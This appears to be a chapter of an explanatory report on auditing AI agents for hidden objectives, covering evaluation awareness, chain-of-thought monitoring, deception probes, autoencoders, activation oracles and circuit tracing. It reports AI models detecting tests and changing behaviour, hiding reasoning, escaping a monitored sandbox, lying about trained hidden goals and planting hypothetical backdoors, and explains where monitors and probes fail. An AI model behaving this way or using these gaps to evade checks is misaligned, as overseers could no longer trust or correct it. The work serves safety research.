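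A model's behaviour may also depend on who is asking. In August 2026, Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, which compared how models treat four groups of 70 named users. For Claude, the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and inserted each user's details, such as an email address, into the prompt. They kept the software version and date constant. To compare models from several companies, they used a plain prompt that stated who the user was. The main result, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026), was that Claude became less confident when it recognised the user as an alignment researcher.

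The study reveals a simple weakness in many audits. A model might know the names of professional evaluators from its training data, so an auditor who logs in under their own name may see slightly different behaviour from what a hospital engineer sees. Auditors can easily avoid this by using ordinary identities. The lower confidence found in the study is very different from concealing a hidden objective, and the study doesn't show that Claude behaves more safely for researchers.

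AISI had concluded by May 2026 that this kind of behaviour already threatened the validity of some audits for misalignment (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls it "evaluation gaming" and defines it as a model identifying a test and changing its behaviour accordingly.

### Reading a model's reasoning

If actions in a test are unreliable evidence of a model's aims, an auditor can read its chain of thought. A transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token, so when a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A complicated plan to deceive an auditor should therefore leave traces in the text.

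*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The leading models it studied were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had called the ability to monitor chains of thought a "unique opportunity" for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile.

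The warning looks justified. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a broader set of tasks, estimating that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

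This makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence for the hospital. If a skilled programmer would need half an hour to design a subtle backdoor, the agent might be able to design it without writing down any planning. Results on mathematics problems may not carry over to planning sabotage, but a certifier can no longer assume that a plan of that size would appear in the chain of thought.

In the Astra system card, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI also reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

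The main cause seems to be the same progress that makes models more useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training, meaning they predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. That stage aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this. Some design changes have the same effect. Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

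A model might also write reasoning that leaves out the important part. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, and that they got worse with more training in the later stages. Wang and colleagues found in November that models can get better at it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or through training on text that other models wrote. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models do when explicitly instructed, and it is still unknown how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

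Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning the monitor doesn't flag and still behave badly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several threats to monitorability, along with designs in which the model reasons in activations instead of words. The paper adds rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants as a new threat. A certifier relying on the chain of thought would therefore need to see the training records.

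An auditor can instead watch what the model does, but that has become harder too. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude episodes in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six overall. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

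### Better tests and staged release

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by removing the cues that give them away. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes a project that looked for these cues and planned to write guidelines for removing them. The cues it found included a user who was too formal, a tool for submitting answers, and words such as "testbed". But a more capable model may detect cues that its testers can't see, and the testers would then believe that they had fixed the problem.

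A stronger reply is to build tests from real use. For its mental health study, Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude when they want support, and used it to make more than 50,000 simulated conversations more realistic. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. The hospital could replay last year's software requests on a copy of its systems. This would largely close the gap between test tasks and ordinary work, but emergencies would still be rare in the sample, and a replayed request might contain an old date or depend on a server that doesn't respond as it should.

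Testers would not have to fool a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Developers could aim for this property, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Testers can check for it by running the same task with obvious and with subtle signs of a test and comparing the results. A change in behaviour reveals a problem, while consistent behaviour is useful evidence only about the cues the testers thought to vary.

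Staged release avoids much of this difficulty, because the trials are real use. The hospital could give the agent work from one ward, then two, then four, and stop if anything went wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* clean uses is probably below 3/*n*, so the next *n* uses should produce no more than about three failures on average. If the hospital can tolerate three failures and repair the damage, it can expand this way without proving that the agent is safe.

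But this only works if somebody notices the failures. A pharmacist checking the order may catch a wrong dose, but a backdoor does no visible damage until someone uses it. The hospital could therefore complete every stage without recording a failure while the agent added a backdoor to each ward's software.

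## How are concepts read from a model's activations?

If the hospital's agent added backdoors only to code that no engineer would read, its activations would have to differ between reviewed and unreviewed code, because its weights are the same for both. An auditor who found that difference would have a warning that the trials had not produced. But an activation is a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers, and a concept such as "nobody will check this" is rarely represented by just one of them.

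Most methods for reading activations assume that each concept corresponds to a direction. If an activation consisted of only two numbers, it would be a point on a page, and each concept would be an arrow. The further the point was along an arrow, the more of that concept the activation would contain. An auditor who knows which concept to look for can search for its direction. Finding concepts that nobody thought of takes a different kind of method, whose output is usually harder to check.

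### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one, an auditor collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at some layer and fits the classifier to the labels. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of numbers of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies the matching entries of w and h, adds up the products and b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability. Training the probe sets w and b.

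Suppose activations had only two numbers and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An activation of (2, 1) gives a total of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is about 0.88. An activation of (0, 1) gives −2, so p is about 0.12. If the property were "no engineer will read this code", only the first activation would raise an alarm.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential probe for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to distinguish between the two instructions. Because the training examples leave out the end of the statement, the probe can't succeed by separating true statements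 from false ones.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The deception probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed, which have little in common with statements about whales.

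A monitor, however, has to use a single threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1%.

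The original deception probe also looks weaker at a fixed threshold. Its creators reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

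Suppose the hospital's agent reports on 10,000 changes and lies about 10 of them. At the corrected rates, the probe would flag about 7 of the lies and about 100 truthful reports. An engineer could easily check these roughly 107 changes, so the probe would be a useful filter. But it would miss about three lies in ten, so it would hardly be reliable enough to justify a certificate.

### Lies of a different kind

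Those rates also apply only if the agent's lies resemble the ones in the test. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, and the average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model contradicted facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

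The activations did contain the information. When the researchers trained a new probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. An auditor who already has examples of the expected lies can therefore build an excellent detector, but a hidden objective may produce kinds of lies that nobody has collected. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes. Even choosing the best wording for each set with hindsight raised the average only to 0.797.

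Cooney and colleagues tested something closer to a hidden objective by training 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief. They kept only lies where the chain of thought showed that the model knew the truth. One model believed that its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When the user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée", which suggests that it held the belief and had not just memorised the denial.

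On these models, the deception probe's AUROC fell to 0.75, from 0.91 on lies that researchers had instructed models to tell. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations barely separated them.

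The probe also did poorly when a model was instructed, rather than trained, to keep the same secret about gender, so training was not the only cause. A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", did well on the instructed model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but its median on the trained models was 0.65.

Larger probes have since recovered much of this loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the text itself reveals whether the final answer is false. Their most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. It scores the model after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No". The result is the difference between the two scores.

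They tested it on eight models with hidden goals, including seven types from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied either a goal it had or a goal it lacked, so the wording could not reveal which denials were lies. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which secretly underperformed at mathematics. That model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suspect that without an example the model didn't believe it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie.

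A much simpler method, which didn't require looking at the activations, did about as well as the probe. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to admitting a lie compared with denying it. This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Probes had a clearer advantage at catching sabotage by coding agents. With one large agent and false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage than a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

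The eighth model had a goal that a good probe could miss completely. When its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" its denial in the free-tier role. An auditor could likewise get a clean result from the hospital's agent by questioning it outside the conditions that activate its goal.

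All these figures depend on correctly labelled lies, which are hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have no aim of misleading Alice, just as an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model told to play a liar may only be acting, and some prompts change what a model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. A probe could do well on such examples and still fail on a model that deceives people to protect a goal. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity, since researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can prove that a test model is lying. The test therefore leaves out any lies that no method can detect.

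### Present or used?

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. A large probe may even compute the property from other information in the activations. To find out whether the model uses a pattern, a researcher needs a causal intervention, which means changing the pattern and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Replacing the pattern therefore affected some tasks that depended on the language,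 but not all of them.

The hospital's auditor could overestimate or underestimate how much the absence of a reviewer affects the agent's code. A probe might correctly detect that the agent's activations encode this absence, even though the information doesn't influence the code. And if changing the pattern the probe detected left the code unchanged, the agent might still be getting the information from elsewhere in its activations.

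### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builder has labels for, and nobody has labelled examples of every goal a model might hide. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list the concepts in a model's activations without labels.

Reading the numbers one at a time doesn't work, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions (numbers in the list). In two dimensions, only two arrows can be at right angles, but three can point 120 degrees apart:

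c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), c₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its reading is 2 along c₁ and −1 along each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present with a strength of 1, they interfere with each other and their readings drop to one half. Superposition therefore works well when few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case. A page about insulin doses, for example, is rarely also about sailing. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of arrows that interfere only slightly.

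A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these arrows, which researchers call features. It is a small network with two steps:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

The first step turns the activation h into a list f, which gives the strength of every feature and is usually much longer than h. The second step adds up the features at those strengths to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

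L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The three arrows above show why the penalty is necessary. They sum to zero, so the activation (2, 0) equals both 2c₁ and 3c₁ + c₂ + c₃. Both versions rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses a single feature.

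The features have no names, so a researcher, or another language model, has to read the passages where a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. Barez and colleagues note that some features never activate, others are duplicates, and training again from a different random start can produce different features, which raises the question of whether any such explanation is unique. They also note that a broad feature can stop responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, the hospital's auditor might watch a feature for insecure code and see no response to a common database attack, because that attack has its own feature.

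Results on practical tasks have been disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers from these features and tested them in difficult conditions, such as with few examples or wrong labels. The features sometimes gave better results on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that simple linear probes were better than these features at recognising harmful requests.

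These comparisons used concepts that already had labels, where a probe should do best. A fairer test is whether the features reveal something nobody has labelled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a model with a planted motive. The features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

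### Natural language autoencoders

The same paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, introduced the natural language autoencoder, a method that describes an activation in sentences. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the explanation must have carried much of the information in the activation.

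Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the rebuilt version, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because explanations that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward.

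The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations had an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the average squared error were 3, the score would be 0.7. Before the main training, the researchers trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of text, which brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

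We can't tell from this score whether the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words, because the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became nonsense while the score kept rising. The finished versions seem to have avoided this, because the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. But better reconstruction did not always make the explanations much more informative. On a test of whether a reader could classify the original text from the explanation, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%.

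A stronger test is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour follows. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

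h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, though, and some of the lines were barely coherent. When the researchers replaced the activation with the rebuilt mouse version, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme did not change at all.

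Another weakness of the test is that the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation and added the resulting difference. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit named no number. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

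The explanations also contain made-up details. In the rabbit example, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims are more often true when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

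An auditor can compare a quotation with the original text, but has no such record for checking a claim that the agent "wants to avoid review". The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may have inferred a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the explanations for themes and confirming them by independent methods. Anthropic already uses the tool this way on new models before release.

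The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how many activations an auditor can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, and one maintenance job by the hospital's agent could easily be longer. The auditor would have to choose which moments and which layer to examine. In the model with the planted motive, explanations from a layer near the middle mentioned the motive, but those from a later layer mentioned only the habits the motive produced.

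### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The hospital's auditor could give it an activation and ask, "Does the model expect anyone to review this code?" Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they know, for instance because the original prompt contained them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on a variety of tasks match or beat earlier methods on auditing benchmarks.

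A direct question is convenient, but it also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident but false explanations. When asked about bypassing electronic locks, one invented an irrelevant reason involving memorable brand names. These oracles had a simple training recipe and a narrow set of questions, so better ones may make fewer such errors. An auditor should still ask the same question in several ways, and ask it about activations where the correct answer is no.

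### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced it as a way to find words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. A small change to an activation at an early layer causes small changes at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for each layer. The lens then computes

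lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Multiplying by J estimates what the activation will contribute at the last layer. The rest is the model's usual final step, in which norm rescales the list, W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context.

The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the lens before Claude answered "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The experiment with the Spanish passage used the same technique.

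It also exposed a limit of the lens. Anthropic found that patterns of this kind make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and that Claude can write fluently without them. If the hospital's agent added backdoors as automatically as it wrote Spanish, the lens might show nothing unusual.

The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions that distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor lists.

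Auditors can also turn the list into a score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this by adding up the probability that the lens gives to chosen groups of words, including words about evaluations. A score is easier to test than a list, but the auditor has to choose the words in advance and so won't notice unexpected ones.

| Method | Does it need labels? | Can it surface a concept nobody looked for? | How can an auditor check its output? |
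|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, examples with and without the property | No | Test it on labelled cases unlike its training data, then change the pattern and watch the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | No, but someone must name the features afterwards | Yes, if it has learned a feature for the concept | Compare the rebuilt activation with the original, then strengthen or weaken a feature |
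| Natural language autoencoder | No, though it starts from model-written summaries | Yes | Compare claims with the text, then edit the explanation and watch the behaviour |
| Activation oracle | Yes, questions with known answers | Sometimes, if the question is open enough | Reword the question and include cases with known answers |
| Jacobian lens | No | Yes, if a single token expresses the concept | Swap the patterns for two words and see whether the answer follows |

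## How completely can a model's computation be explained?

Using a probe or a lens, the hospital's auditor might find that the agent has registered that nobody will read its code. To find out what the agent does with that information, the auditor has to trace the computation from the input to the finished code. Researchers do this by looking for circuits, which are sets of connected internal components that together produce a particular behaviour, such as closing a bracket or refusing a request.

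If researchers could explain every circuit in a model, a certifier could check it for a hidden objective much as a reviewer checks ordinary software. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the old hope of reverse-engineering a model so fully that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since stopped aiming for this, and Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change.

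### Swapping values between two inputs

To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, a researcher can run the model on two inputs and copy the component's activation from one run into the other. Suppose the auditor gives the hospital's agent the same task twice. The first version says that an engineer will read the change, and the second says that it will go live automatically. The agent leaves out a security check 2% of the time in the first version and 62% of the time in the second. The auditor then repeats the first version, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. If the agent now leaves out the check 50% of the time, the swap has reproduced

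(0.50 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.8,

or 80% of the difference between the two versions. That is good evidence that the component passes on the information about review and that the agent acts on it.

A small effect is harder to interpret. Disabling a component may barely change the output even when the model normally relies on it, because another component does the same job or later components compensate for the change. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. An auditor therefore can't safely rule out a component just because disabling it had little or no effect.

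### From Dallas to Austin

A model has far too many components to test every combination this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using "attribution graphs", which can suggest which combinations to test. Each graph maps how features contributed to one another and to the answer on a single prompt.

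They first needed components that a person could understand, and single neurons in an MLP often aren't. They therefore trained a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the MLPs will compute from it. At each layer,

MLP output = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

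where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the list of numbers that the feature adds, and e is the error, meaning everything that the features failed to reproduce. The researchers add e back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, so that the replacement model matches the original on that prompt. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. One feature's direct contribution to another is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3.

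The researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude answered with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer.

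The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied. A correct explanation of one route can therefore leave out another that leads to the same answer.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key steps within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. If the same rate of success held for the hospital's agent, an auditor who traced 100 of its decisions would get about 25 useful explanations and would have no grounds for assuming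 that the other 75 decisions were harmless. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also shows only what the model did with the information it attended to, not why it attended to that information. If the agent adds a backdoor because it attended to the words "goes live automatically", the graph doesn't explain the most important step.

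Researchers have made some progress on these problems since March 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a later extension of the method partly explains attention patterns, but that the results are rarely simple. According to the index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers found in October 2025 that the mechanism behind a counting task had a geometric structure, which is hard to capture with a method that describes everything as a list of separate features. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas", more reliably than its predecessors, but it doesn't show how those concepts connect.

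### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is disabled. It is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour. Researchers usually measure faithfulness as an average over many inputs, and a circuit can score very well while leaving out the component that matters most to a certifier.

Suppose the hospital's agent adds a backdoor whenever the sum of two internal components, A and B, is above zero. A contributes −4 on every change. B contributes 6 if the input suggests that nobody will read the change, which happens in 10 of the agent's 10,000 changes, and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A and tests it by freezing B at its average value, which is 6 × 10/10,000 = 0.006.

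| | 9,990 ordinary changes | 10 unread changes |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | −4 | −4 |
| Component B | 0 | 6 |
| Full model | −4, no backdoor | 2, backdoor |
| Circuit with B frozen | −3.994, no backdoor | −3.994, no backdoor |

The circuit matches the full model on 99.9% of changes but on none of the ten that matter. If the researcher tested it on 200 randomly chosen changes, there would be an 82% chance that the sample included no unread changes, in which case the circuit would get a perfect score. The researcher could expose the problem by testing more unread changes, but would first have to suspect that those were the important ones. An explanation that researchers have checked only on ordinary inputs therefore shares a weakness of behavioural testing.

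A connection can also look unimportant in a graph and still decide the outcome. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to seek high scores from the flawed automatic graders used in training. One of the graders' biases was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, this answer came mostly from a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, and only weakly from features representing the graders' biases. Yet when the researchers suppressed the weakly connected features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Researchers usually simplify a graph by deleting its weak connections, which in this case could have removed the link to the model's hidden goal.

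An explanation can also score well on average and still miss much of what a model computes. The usual score is the "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that an autoencoder might capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. The missing features could include the rare ones that an auditor is looking for.

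In a stricter test called causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with values from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and check that the output stays the same. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone can devise. Researchers use weaker measures because those distinguish between methods. Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs a common standard and propose a framework that evaluates explanations along five dimensions. For a certificate, the inputs on which an explanation was tested matter as much as its score.

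### Models that are easier to read

Developers could train a model to have fewer connections, instead of trying to untangle a finished one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that learned to predict Python code. After every training step, a program set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few other parts of the network.

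The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, freezing the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, which showed that the model needed those components.

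One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it was single or double. Several layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Understanding a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

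Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two open brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly predict one.

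The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Making the list longer caused the error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A certifier would want this kind of result because the explanation revealed a failure that ordinary test cases could easily have missed. The successful prediction is also much more convincing than a high average score, since a wrong explanation would have been unlikely to predict such a specific mistake.

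Even these circuits are not isolated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses 9, and some of these components respond to other things in other kinds of text. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. This is a serious limitation for an auditor searching for hidden objectives, who doesn't know the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports some progress on reading such models piece by piece. It finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

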